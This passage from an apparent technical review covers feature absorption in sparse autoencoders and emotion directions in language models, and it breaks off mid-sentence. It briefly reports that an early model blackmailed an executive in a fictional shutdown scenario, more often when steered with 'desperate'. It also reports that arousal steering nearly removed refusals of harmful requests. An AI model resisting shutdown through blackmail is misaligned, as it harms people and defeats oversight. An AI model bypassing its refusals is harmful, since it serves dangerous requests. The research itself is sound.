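Both versions reconstruct every activation exactly. After absorption, the grief feature alone adds both directions to the reconstruction, and the encoder weight of −1 keeps the sadness feature inactive on grief texts. Each of the five grief texts therefore has one fewer active feature, so the penalty falls from 25 to 20 and training favours the second version.

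Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption δ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). They give the sadness feature an encoder weight of −δ for grief and add δ times the sadness direction to what the grief feature writes. Reconstruction remains perfect at every δ, and the average total strength is

P(sadness without grief) + (2 − δ) × P(grief)

With the numbers above, this is 0.15 + (2 − δ) × 0.05, which falls from 0.25 to 0.20 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

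The grief direction (1, 1) is longer than 1, and longer directions are a known way to artificially lower the L1 penalty. If we fix the length at 1, as Bricken and colleagues do, the grief feature needs a strength of 1.41 and the total is about 22, which is still a reduction, though a smaller one. TopK has no penalty on strength, but absorption still improves the reconstruction by freeing a place for another feature. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a small simulation with BatchTopK.

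The proof shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training will produce it. Simulations with four concepts in perpendicular directions tested whether it does. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one correct feature for each. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the features for those two concepts showed absorption, and the other two features were unaffected.

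Real emotions don't always occur together so reliably, since a person can grieve without much sadness. Chanin and colleagues also simulated a narrow concept that occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature then had a strength of 1 when the general concept occurred alone but 0.67 when both concepts were present, which they call partial absorption. If a sadness feature activates more weakly than expected on grief, partial absorption could be the reason.

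### Absorption in real models

Detecting absorption in a language model requires a concept for which the right answer is always known, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words. They prompted Google's Gemma 2 2B to name a word's first letter, and trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to identify the letter from the model's activations. They then looked for the autoencoder feature that best matched each probe.

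One dictionary of about 16,000 features had a convincing feature for words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on every S-word and nothing else. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Another feature, which responded to "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

This second feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature did on other S-words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it lowered the score for the correct letter by more than 6 relative to the other letters, and no other feature had an effect near 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its direction and repeated the ablation, the effect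 disappeared. So the "short" feature was supplying information about the first letter, which its label doesn't suggest.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma and some trained for the paper on two other models. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features. The paper's count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features for a letter were completely inactive and one other feature had by far the largest effect. The count also stops at layer 17, because in later layers the model has already moved the information about the word's first letter to another position.

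Spelling is an unusual concept, so these rates may not carry over to emotions. But absorption also affects concepts based on meaning. Bussmann and colleagues studied a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which had its own feature.

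Absorption is hard to notice from top-activating examples. The strongest examples for the sadness feature in the table would all be sad texts, with no sign that grief is missing. Finding the gap requires collecting texts about many kinds of sadness and checking whether the feature is active on them. This tests what Templeton and colleagues call sensitivity, which they found harder to measure than whether an active feature's label fits, partly because it is difficult to collect texts about a concept without bias. Ablation would not reveal the gap either, as with the two funeral features, because the sadness feature is already at zero on texts about grief.

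### Combined features and the search for basic units

Independent concepts can also end up in one feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. This makes the activations sparser but spreads "blue" over three features. Similarly, a dictionary might have separate features for grief at funerals, grief in war reports and grief in song lyrics.

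A small set of words can form many combinations. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. These form nearly 30,000 possible sentences but only 159 pairs of a word and a grammatical position. They approximated each model's activation for a sentence by combining a vector for each word with a vector for its position. This accounted for over 60% of the variance in the activations of the language models they tested. The result covers only one sentence pattern, but it suggests that models represent combinations using reusable parts. If so, a dictionary with a separate feature for each combination would misrepresent how the model organises them.

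Dictionaries of different widths divide concepts differently, but Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is one ideal set of features, which dictionary learning would find if the dictionary could be arbitrarily wide. A narrower dictionary would be a summary of this set. Leask and colleagues tested the idea with ten autoencoders, eight of which were trained on GPT-2 Small and had between 768 and 98,304 features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

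One test for completeness is to insert features from a wider dictionary into a narrower one. If the reconstruction improves, the new feature carries information that the narrower dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the new feature duplicates information already there. In GPT-2, features tended to improve the reconstruction when their decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the narrower dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the narrowest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Narrow dictionaries therefore omit some of the information in wider ones, rather than only summarising it.

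To test whether features can be broken into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first, which had 49,152 features. The second, a meta-SAE, rebuilt each direction from a few of its 2,304 components. It rebuilt the direction of an "Albert Einstein" feature from components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. An Android feature broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given a set of components and five candidate features, a language model picked the right feature 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

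Absorption predicts this kind of result. A "short" feature that writes "starts with S" is a small version of an Einstein feature that writes "starts with E". A feature can therefore be monosemantic in what triggers it but composite in what it writes. The triggers of the grief feature in the table share one meaning, but its decoder direction is the sum of two concept directions, so using it to amplify grief in steering would also amplify sadness.

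The breakdown is only partial, since the meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The Einstein feature's direction may also contain something specific to Einstein that the components miss. The meta-SAE was also trained to be sparse, so its components could have the same faults as ordinary features. They closely resemble the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same width. We would expect this if wide dictionaries combine the features of narrow ones, but it gives no reason to think that the components are the basic units.

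Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They studied two small models, and recommend trying several dictionary widths and choosing the one that suits the task. So if one dictionary has no general sadness feature, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent sadness in general.

### Nested autoencoders as a remedy

Bussmann and Neel Nanda, who worked on both papers, also helped to develop a reply to these problems. It is the Matryoshka design, named after the Russian dolls, which Pach and colleagues also used. Each of its nested groups of features has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up the errors:

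loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + …

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest group, x̂₂ the reconstruction from the next, and the last term uses the whole dictionary. The autoencoder still limits how many features are active.

This penalizes absorption. In the grief example, the first group could contain only the sadness feature and the second group both features. For a grief text, represented as (1, 1), the first group reconstructs (1, 0) if the sadness feature is active, with a squared error of 1. If the grief feature has absorbed this case and the sadness feature is inactive, the first group reconstructs (0, 0), with an error of 2. The whole dictionary reconstructs the text perfectly either way. Absorption therefore uses one fewer active feature but adds 1 to the error, so it no longer lowers the total loss unless sparsity has a very large weight.

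Bussmann and colleagues trained nested dictionaries of 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048 features in the smallest group, and compared them with BatchTopK dictionaries of the same width. With an average of 40 active features, they got these results:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance accounted for | 72% | 70% |

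Both designs received similar ratings for how well labels predicted the features' activity, but the nested dictionaries were better at separating correlated concepts. In one test, the researchers took a classifier that had learned to recognise professions from data in which profession was correlated with gender, and ablated the gender features. The classifier then recognised professions more accurately with the nested design than with the other, which suggests that the nested features separated the two concepts better. The nested design took about 50% longer to train.

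These results weaken the claim that absorption is unavoidable in sparse autoencoders, but they don't show that nested dictionaries find canonical units. Researchers still choose the group sizes, and a different choice could place a concept such as sadness at another level. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels. Protecting broad features also conflicts with one measure of monosemanticity. The early groups hold these features, and the first group had the lowest MonoSemanticity scores in tests on photographs by Pach and colleagues.

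### Concepts with more than one dimension

In the examples so far, each basic concept was assumed to have a single direction. A concept that varies in two dimensions will need several features, however well the autoencoder is trained. Weekdays may be an example. Leask and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues (2024) that a cluster of features in GPT-2 forms a cycle when the model processes the names of the days. Researchers dispute whether such circles show that the model has a genuinely two-dimensional concept.

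The time of year is a simple example because it changes continuously and repeats. Suppose a model represents it as a point on a circle, with the December solstice at the top, the March equinox on the right, the June solstice at the bottom and the September equinox on the left. A single feature that points to the December solstice would have the same strength in early February and early November, since both are 45 degrees away. It could indicate how close a date is to the solstice, but not whether the solstice is coming or has passed.

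Now let the dictionary have *n* features whose directions are evenly spaced around the circle, and let only one be active at a time. The best it can do for any date is to use the nearest direction at the right strength. If the date is at an angle φ from that direction, the reconstruction misses it by sin φ. Neighbouring directions are 360/*n* degrees apart, so the worst case is halfway between two of them, at 180/*n* degrees. In radians, the worst error is

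sin(π/*n*)

With four features, one for each solstice and equinox, the largest error for any date is 0.71, most of the radius. Eight features reduce it to 0.38 and sixteen to 0.20. To keep the error below 0.1 for every date, the dictionary would need 32 features. Each would look monosemantic because its strongest examples would come from the same week or two of the year, and someone reading the labels might think the model had 32 separate concepts.

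If two features may be active at once, the four original ones reconstruct the whole circle exactly. Early February is 0.71 times the December direction plus 0.71 times the March direction, and every other date is a similar mixture of two neighbours. Three features would also be enough if they were 120 degrees apart. Allowing two active features instead of one therefore reduces the number needed for the same circle in the same model from 32 to three or four, and removes the small remaining error.

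An L1 penalty also favours extra features, although it doesn't limit how many are active. Exactly reconstructing a point halfway between two neighbouring directions takes a total strength of 1/cos(π/*n*), as shown in the table.

| Evenly spaced features | Worst error with one active | Total strength at the halfway point with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

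Going from four features to eight cuts the total strength needed halfway between two neighboring features by about a quarter, but going from eight to sixteen cuts it by only another 6%. A wide dictionary with spare features could still reduce its loss by dividing the circle more finely, without capturing any new information about the time of year.

The number of features an autoencoder uses for a concept depends partly on its sparsity rule and the size of its dictionary. For example, Chanin and colleagues found that autoencoders with fewer features active at once split the first letter of a word over more features. This matters for emotions because some psychologists arrange them in a circle, and an autoencoder may split a circle over several features.

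## Emotion concepts in psychology and as directions in language models

Whether one feature can represent an emotion depends partly on what an emotion is, and psychologists disagree about that. Their theories imply very different things about what a feature for anger would have to respond to. The theories weren't designed with autoencoders in mind, so the numbers of features given below are inferences from them. Most of the theories are about emotions in people, whereas a language model learns only from what people write about emotions.

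### What the theories suggest about the number of features

Paul Ekman argued that a few emotions are basic, meaning that they evolved, occur in every culture and have their own facial expressions. In a study published in 1971, he and Wallace Friesen told short stories to Fore people in Papua New Guinea, who had had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to pick the matching face from a few photographs. The Fore participants mostly picked the faces that Westerners would pick for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, surprise and fear, although adults did not reliably tell fear from surprise. If emotion concepts followed this list, six features might be enough, one for each emotion. But Ekman later described each basic emotion as a family of related states, and a wide dictionary could easily have a feature for each state.

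James Russell's 1980 circumplex model describes emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated they are) instead of listing them. He had people sort 28 words for feelings by similarity, and the words formed a rough circle, with "excited" in the pleasant and activated part and "gloomy" nearly opposite. A feature's strength can't be negative, so the two dimensions would need four features, one for each end of each dimension. None of the four would be specific to anger, because fear, which is close to anger on the circle, would also activate "unpleasant" and "activated". An autoencoder that allowed only one feature to be active at a time would need more than four.

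Russell later treated valence and arousal as raw material for emotions, not as emotions themselves. He called this material core affect (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*). An emotion arises when a person attributes core affect to a cause and gives it a name from their culture. For example, a pleasant, activated state might become excitement if the person attributes it to an unexpected gift. On this view, four features could represent how someone feels, but identifying the emotion would also require features for its cause.

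Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner (2017) found more categories of emotion than Ekman and more dimensions than Russell. They collected people's reports of what they felt while watching 2,185 short videos, and distinguished 27 kinds of emotion, including awe, nostalgia and awkwardness. These categories described the reports better than valence and arousal did, but they blended into one another, for example from anxiety through fear to horror. This suggests that a sparse autoencoder would have at least 27 emotion features, with two of them moderately active on a video that falls between two categories. A wide dictionary might add more features for the points in between.

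Appraisal theorists explain an emotion by how a person evaluates a situation. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth (1985) asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions and found six dimensions that distinguished them, including how certain people were about what was happening and who was responsible for it. People tend to feel anger if they hold someone else responsible for a bad event, guilt if they hold themselves responsible, and sadness if they blame circumstances. A dictionary with two features for each dimension would need up to twelve features, which all 15 emotions would share. Anger would then be a pattern across several features, none specific to anger.

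Beverley Fehr and James Russell (1984) argued that the concept of emotion has no strict definition, only better and worse examples. People in their studies considered happiness, love, anger and fear better examples of emotion than awe or respect. Specific emotions may work the same way, with some cases of grief more typical than others. A single feature could represent this by activating more strongly on more typical cases, but a sparse autoencoder tends to lose weak activations. For example, a JumpReLU feature for grief might be active on a widow crying at a funeral but stay below its threshold on a man watering his late wife's plants. The autoencoder would then miss the grief in the second case unless another feature represented it.

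Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion goes furthest in rejecting the idea that instances of an emotion share a common core. She argues that no expression or bodily state is common to all instances of anger, and that people construct each one from past experience, using concepts they learned from their culture. An angry person might shout, cry or go very quiet. The theory doesn't rule out a single anger feature, although it seems to require a large and open-ended set, with one feature for each kind of instance. Barrett also holds that a shared word helps people group instances that have little else in common. A model trained on text constantly encounters such words, so it could learn a general representation of anger from them.

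The inferred number therefore ranges from four to indefinitely many. Even if a model represents anger with many features, their contributions may add up to a consistent direction, which researchers can look for without an autoencoder.

### Finding an emotion direction from labelled stories

The largest study of this kind comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, they had the model write one-paragraph stories about a character who feels it, with 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics, such as a neighbour wanting to build a fence. This produced about 205,000 stories in all. They told the model to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue,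 thoughts and setting, and never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym.

The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. Averaging again over all the stories for one emotion gave a single list of numbers, from which they subtracted the mean across emotions:

direction for grief = average for grief stories − average for all emotions

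The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Because the stories for each emotion cover the same topics, it also removes much of the effect of topic.

Some of the resulting directions still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues collected activations on dialogues without emotional content and applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular line that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They took enough of these lines, called components, to account for half the variance in the neutral text and removed them from every emotion direction. For example, if the grief direction is (2, 1, 0.5) and neutral text varies mainly in the third number, the corrected direction is (2, 1, 0). The main findings were similar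 without this step.

Neither correction can remove content that occurs mainly with one emotion. If stories about grief mention hospitals far more often than other stories, and the neutral dialogues hardly mention them, the grief direction will still partly represent hospitals. The researchers think some such confounds probably remain.

Subtracting the mean also makes each direction depend on the other words in the list. The grief direction, for example, is the difference between grief and the average emotion in the list. If every word were for an unpleasant emotion, the mean would be unpleasant too, and subtracting it would remove most of the unpleasantness from the grief direction. The actual list leans towards unpleasant emotions. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the directions into ten clusters, 98 of the 171 words fell into the three clusters for fear, despair and anger.

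Several tests suggest that the directions capture more than details specific to the stories they came from. In a large collection of other documents, the passages whose activations had the largest components along each direction illustrated the corresponding emotion. The logit lens showed that the "sad" direction promotes words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "desperate" direction promotes "urgent" and "bankrupt". In another test, a user told the model how much Tylenol, a painkiller, they had taken. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the activation just before the model's reply had a larger component along the "afraid" direction and a smaller one along "calm", although only a number in the prompt had changed.

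### Valence and arousal in the model

Directions for similar emotions, such as sadness and grief, had a high cosine similarity, while those for joy and sadness were roughly opposite. Sofroniew and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the 171 directions. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene and reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

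This is a rough version of Russell's circle, but the two components leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance may come from confounds in the stories, but some distinguishes emotions that are close together on the circle. For example, "angry" and "afraid" are both unpleasant and activated, yet they fell into different clusters. Four features, one for each end of each dimension, would therefore lose much of what these directions contain.

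Some clusters seem to reflect shared situations more than shared feelings. One cluster, which Claude named "Competitive Pride", groups "proud" and "self-confident" with "greedy", "smug", "triumphant" and "vindictive". The list contains no word for esteem, respect or admiration, so the study cannot show which clusters those would fall into.

Sofroniew and colleagues find this geometry unsurprising, and expect that a simple text-embedding model, or even the emotion words alone, might produce something similar. They treat the geometry as a check that the directions are sensible. Stronger evidence that the model uses the directions has to come from changing its activations.

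### Changing the model's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between the two activities in every pair, in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. They then computed an Elo score for each activity, using the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. The scores ranged from 521 to 2,885. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" direction more strongly tended to have lower scores (−0.74).

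To test whether the directions affect these choices, the researchers steered the model on the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with each emotion closely followed its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

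This is good evidence that the directions influence the model's choices, but weaker evidence that they do so by representing particular emotions. More pleasant emotions tended to correlate more positively with preference (r = 0.76), so much of the effect could come from valence, which many emotions share. The steering was also strong, with an added vector half as long as a typical activation. In a separate test at the same strength, the model no longer seemed to process the prompt correctly. When steered with "blissful" and asked to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud. An activity may therefore have scored higher because the model misread it.

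Steering at a tenth of that strength changed how often an early version of the model chose blackmail in a fictional scenario. The model learned that it would be shut down and that it could blackmail the executive responsible, which it did 22% of the time without steering. Adding the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" also made blackmail less common, which valence alone can't explain.

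Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the directions as inherited from pretraining, when the model learns to predict human writing. Later training as an assistant changes how active they are. Part of the evidence comes from repeating the preference experiment on the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Steering worked similarly, and its effects again followed the correlations (r = 0.87). However, Sofroniew and colleagues used the finished model's directions rather than computing new ones. The result therefore shows that those directions already influenced the base model's choices, but not that directions computed from the base model's own averages would point the same way. Anthropic also states that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

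### More than one direction for the same emotion

The story-based method gives one direction per emotion word, but the model may also represent the same emotion in other ways. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion, then computed separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. For the same emotion, the two directions were nearly at right angles. Whether the speaker was the human or the assistant made little difference. The story-based directions were closer to the current speaker's directions than to the other speaker's.

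When the researchers steered the model by adding the direction for the speaker's own fear, the assistant wrote that it needed help, but it offered reassurance when they added the direction for the other person's fear. The direction for the other person's anger was closest to the speaker's own directions for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", so it may partly represent how to respond to anger.

Another set of directions came from dialogues in which a speaker had one emotion but showed another, such as a desperate employee who stays calm in front of a colleague. These directions had little similarity to the story-based ones for the same emotions. In ordinary text, the one for anger was active when people said they were not angry but had reason to be. Sofroniew and colleagues call this emotion deflection. A model could therefore have separate features for "I am angry", "you are angry" and "I am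 hiding my anger", and someone might reasonably label all three "anger".

A direction found by training on labelled examples can also represent very little. The researchers tried to find one that would track a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even while the speaker talked about something else. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 emotions in five kinds of generated dialogue. On held-out examples, its accuracy was between 71% and 83% for four kinds and 39% for the fifth, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they applied it to ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest responses had little recognisable emotion. The classifier had probably learned patterns peculiar to the generated dialogues, so its accuracy on held-out examples was not enough to show that it had learned the concept.

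All these directions come from labelled examples, and the paper reports no experimental results for autoencoder features. It credits Wes Gurnee with early explorations of emotion-related features that helped inform the project. Its related work section mentions a study by Wu and colleagues that used sparse autoencoders to extract emotion features. The paper is therefore evidence about emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it doesn't show how many autoencoder features each direction would correspond to.

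### The same geometry in open models

Sun and colleagues looked for valence and arousal in three open-weight models: Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They used online comments instead of generated stories. The comments came from GoEmotions, a dataset that people had labelled with 27 emotions (not the same 27 as Cowen and Keltner's). For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of each comment and subtracted the average for neutral comments.

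Each model rated the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and a regression then found the combinations of principal components that best matched the ratings. These combinations, rather than the first two components, were used to represent valence and arousal. In Llama, the first component alone correlated at 0.89 with valence, but no single component correlated above 0.54 with arousal. Combining several components raised the correlations to 0.97 and 0.87. Some improvement is expected because the regression chose the combinations to match these same ratings.

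A fairer test used human ratings of 44,728 English words. The words' positions along Llama's valence axis correlated with the valence ratings at up to 0.71, but the highest correlation for arousal was 0.23. The evidence for a general arousal axis is therefore much weaker than that for valence. Sun and colleagues suggest that the arousal correlation is low because arousal depends on the situation, which an isolated word doesn't provide.

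The evidence that the emotions form a circle is also stronger in some models than in others. Sun and colleagues fitted a circle to the 27 emotions and divided their average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. On a perfect ring, all the distances would be equal, so the score would be infinite. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2√2, or about 2.83. Llama scored 4.08, Qwen3-8B 3.13 and Qwen3-14B 2.76. By this measure, Llama's emotions are somewhat ring-like, but Qwen3-14B's are no more ring-like than a filled disc. Two dimensions can still be useful without a circle, but the case for features tiling a ring would be weaker.

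Steering Llama along either axis changed what the model wrote. Sun and colleagues used neutral prompts and had another model rate the replies from 1 to 5. The strongest steering towards pleasant valence raised the valence rating by 0.75, and steering the other way lowered it by 0.73. Steering towards high arousal raised the arousal rating by 0.50 and hardly changed valence. But steering towards pleasant valence raised the arousal rating by 0.49, almost as much as steering towards high arousal did. The researchers attribute this to language itself, since people tend to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant text as more arousing.

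Steering along these axes also changed behaviour that isn't obviously emotional. On one set of harmful requests, strong steering towards high arousal cut the refusal rate from 87% to 5%. Sun and colleagues propose an explanation they call lexical mediation. Words that typically begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "can't", occupy a different region of the valence and arousal plane from words such as "sure". Steering makes one group more likely than the other, and the rest of the reply continues from those first words. If this is right, an emotion direction can change behaviour by promoting certain words, without the model using the concept of an emotion to decide what to do. This explanation would fit Claude's preferences less well, because there Claude answered only with the letter A or B.

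### Emotion concepts or associated words

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) poses a more direct challenge by repeating part of the Claude study with static word vectors. A static vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. It is computed from the words that tend to appear near that word, and it is the same in every sentence. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a story ignores their order and therefore most of what happens in the story. If these averages can also identify the story's emotion, then a language model's success at identifying it does not show that the model understands the story.

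The averages did reproduce the main evidence, since they could be used to recognise the emotion of a story, even when the topic was new or the story never named the emotion. A story written without a word or its synonyms can still contain the words that usually occur around it. For example, one of the Claude stories for "desperate" is about a man who has lost his job and his wife and now faces arrest, and many of its words often appear near "desperate" in other texts.

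*World Properties without World Models* also tested directions made only from the static vectors of the emotion words. These reproduced most of the result, but the story-based directions were reliably more accurate, by 0.06 to 0.28 depending on the comparison. So stories add something beyond the emotion word, although it may only be a wider range of associated words.

Anthropic did not release the original stories, so *World Properties without World Models* tests the procedure on new stories and does not test Claude on the same ones. It examines whether the directions encode concepts, but not whether they influence behaviour. Some of the results from Claude would be hard to reproduce with averaged word vectors. In Claude's later layers, the projection onto an emotion's direction dropped to near zero when a user said they were not feeling that emotion. When a prompt described two people with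 different emotions and then mentioned one of them again, that person's emotion became active and the other's stayed low. Averaging ignores word order, so the result doesn't record which person felt which emotion.

Recognising the emotion of a story seems to be weak evidence for an emotion concept, and the tests with negation, two people and changing doses seem to be better evidence. Similarly, a feature that is active on stories about grief may be responding to words that usually occur with grief, and banning the word "grief" from the stories would not reveal this.

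### One direction, three features

An emotion direction does not have to correspond to a single feature, even if it represents a concept and not just associated words. The direction is an average, so it doesn't show how many features contributed to it. In an invented example, two models represent three kinds of grief story with activations of three numbers, and averaging the three kinds equally gives the same direction in both. In model A, stories about funerals, absence and keepsakes each activate a different feature, giving (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In model B, all three kinds activate a single grief feature with the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) and a strength of 1.73, giving about (1, 1, 1).

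| Story | Activation in model A | Activation in model B |
|---|---|---|
| A burial | (3, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| An empty chair at dinner | (0, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| A dead friend's letters | (0, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Average | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Suppose the stories for the other emotions average to zero, so that subtracting the mean changes nothing. The grief direction is then (1, 1, 1) in both models. In model A, it is the sum of three feature directions:

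(1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1)

In model B, the grief direction is the direction of one feature. Each of the six activations has a projection of 1.73 onto the grief direction, so it detects every story equally well in both models. A researcher who saw only the direction and these projections could not tell the models apart. Covering many situations, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their 100 topics, makes a direction more general but also lets more narrow features contribute to it.

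A search for the feature that best matches the grief direction would give different results in the two models. In model B, the grief feature has a cosine similarity of 1 with the direction, while in model A each of the three features has a similarity of only 0.58. If *n* features at right angles contribute equally, the similarity of each is 1/√*n*, which falls to 0.2 for 25 features. Features in a real dictionary overlap, so the figures would differ, but we would still expect every feature to have a low similarity to an emotion direction if the emotion is spread over many of them. Low similarity could also mean that the direction contains confounds, or that the dictionary is missing a relevant feature.

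Removing the direction reduces every grief activation to zero in model B. In model A, it changes the burial story's activations from (3, 0, 0) to (2, −1, −1), so the funerals feature keeps two-thirds of its strength. Ablating the funerals feature instead would reduce the burial story's activations to zero but leave the other two stories unchanged.

Steering is less informative. Adding (3, 3, 3) to a neutral activation in model A would activate all three features at once, although no story in the table does this. The model might then write a convincing passage about grief that mentions a burial, an empty chair and old letters. In model B, the same steering would strongly activate the one grief feature and could produce similar output. Successful steering with an emotion direction is therefore not evidence that a single feature represents the emotion. Testing that requires measuring individual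 features on separate examples and comparing the effect of one feature with that of several.

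## Experiments on how many features an emotion needs

The statement that one feature represents grief could mean four different things, and researchers can test each one separately.

| Test | What the feature has to do | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Its strength alone separates texts about grief from other texts | It is active on funerals but not on a dead friend's letters |
| Removal | Setting it to zero stops the model from recognising grief | Other features carry the same information |
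| Addition | Steering with it alone makes the model express grief | The model writes about coffins and nothing else |
| Exclusivity | It is inactive on texts without grief | It is also active on loneliness |

A feature can pass one test and fail another. Suppose 100 texts in a collection of 1,000 are about grief. A feature that is active on 20 of those and on nothing else passes the exclusivity test but misses 80% of the texts about grief. A feature that is active on all 100 and on 300 other unhappy texts doesn't miss any texts about grief, but they make up only a quarter of the texts it is active on.

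Removing a feature and adding it can also give conflicting results. If either of two features is enough for the model to recognise grief, adding one produces recognition, but removing one may change nothing. If recognition requires both, removing either stops it, but adding only one has no effect. So a feature that passes the removal test may still be one of several that recognition requires.

### Probing with the best k features

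Researchers can turn the detection test into a count by limiting how much of an activation a probe may use. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restricted these simple classifiers to a few neurons to see how many a concept needed. The same method works for autoencoder features. To count the features for grief, one records every feature's strength on texts with and without grief, ranks the features by how much their average strength differs between the two groups, and trains a probe on only the best *k*. Repeating this for larger values of *k* might give results like these invented ones:

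| Features the probe may use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 8 | 91% |
| The whole activation | 93% |

Here we would say that grief needs about four features, because doubling the number to eight adds only one point. The cut-off is a choice. Chanin and colleagues used this method to count the features for a word's first letter, and they counted a feature if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

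The number of features needed also depends on the texts being tested. Suppose grief occurs in ten equally common situations, and the dictionary has one feature for each. A single feature then detects 10% of the grief texts, five features detect half, and all ten are needed to detect every one. If all the grief texts were about funerals, one feature would be enough with the same model and dictionary.

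A probe may need only a few features to detect an emotion even if none of them represents that emotion. Because a probe can subtract features as well as add them, it might detect anger with just two, by taking a feature for unpleasant, agitated states and subtracting one for danger to exclude fear. A probe also shows only that the information is available, so finding out whether the model uses the features requires removing them.

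### A sadness feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues described an early example of the removal test in 2024. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". Then they searched the dictionary of 1 million features for those whose ablation most reduced the score for "sad" relative to "happy".

Two features ranked highest. One responds to people who want time to themselves, and it was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness, crying and grief, and it was active on "John feels", before the text had named any emotion. The sadness feature was therefore responding to something the model had inferred, which is better evidence of an emotion concept than activity on the word "sad" would be. But the model also relied on the feature for wanting to be alone, which isn't an emotion feature. The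 researchers used this single prompt to illustrate their method, so it provides little evidence about sadness in general.

### Six emotions in seven models

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) ran the removal test on a much larger scale. They tested seven open models from the Gemma and Llama families, which have published autoencoders for every layer, on 9,870 texts whose writers had named their own emotion as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. Each prompt contained one text and ended with "the emotion implied is:". The model's answer was whichever of the six emotion words scored highest as the next word. They measured features only at the last token of the prompt.

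They selected the features for each emotion as follows:

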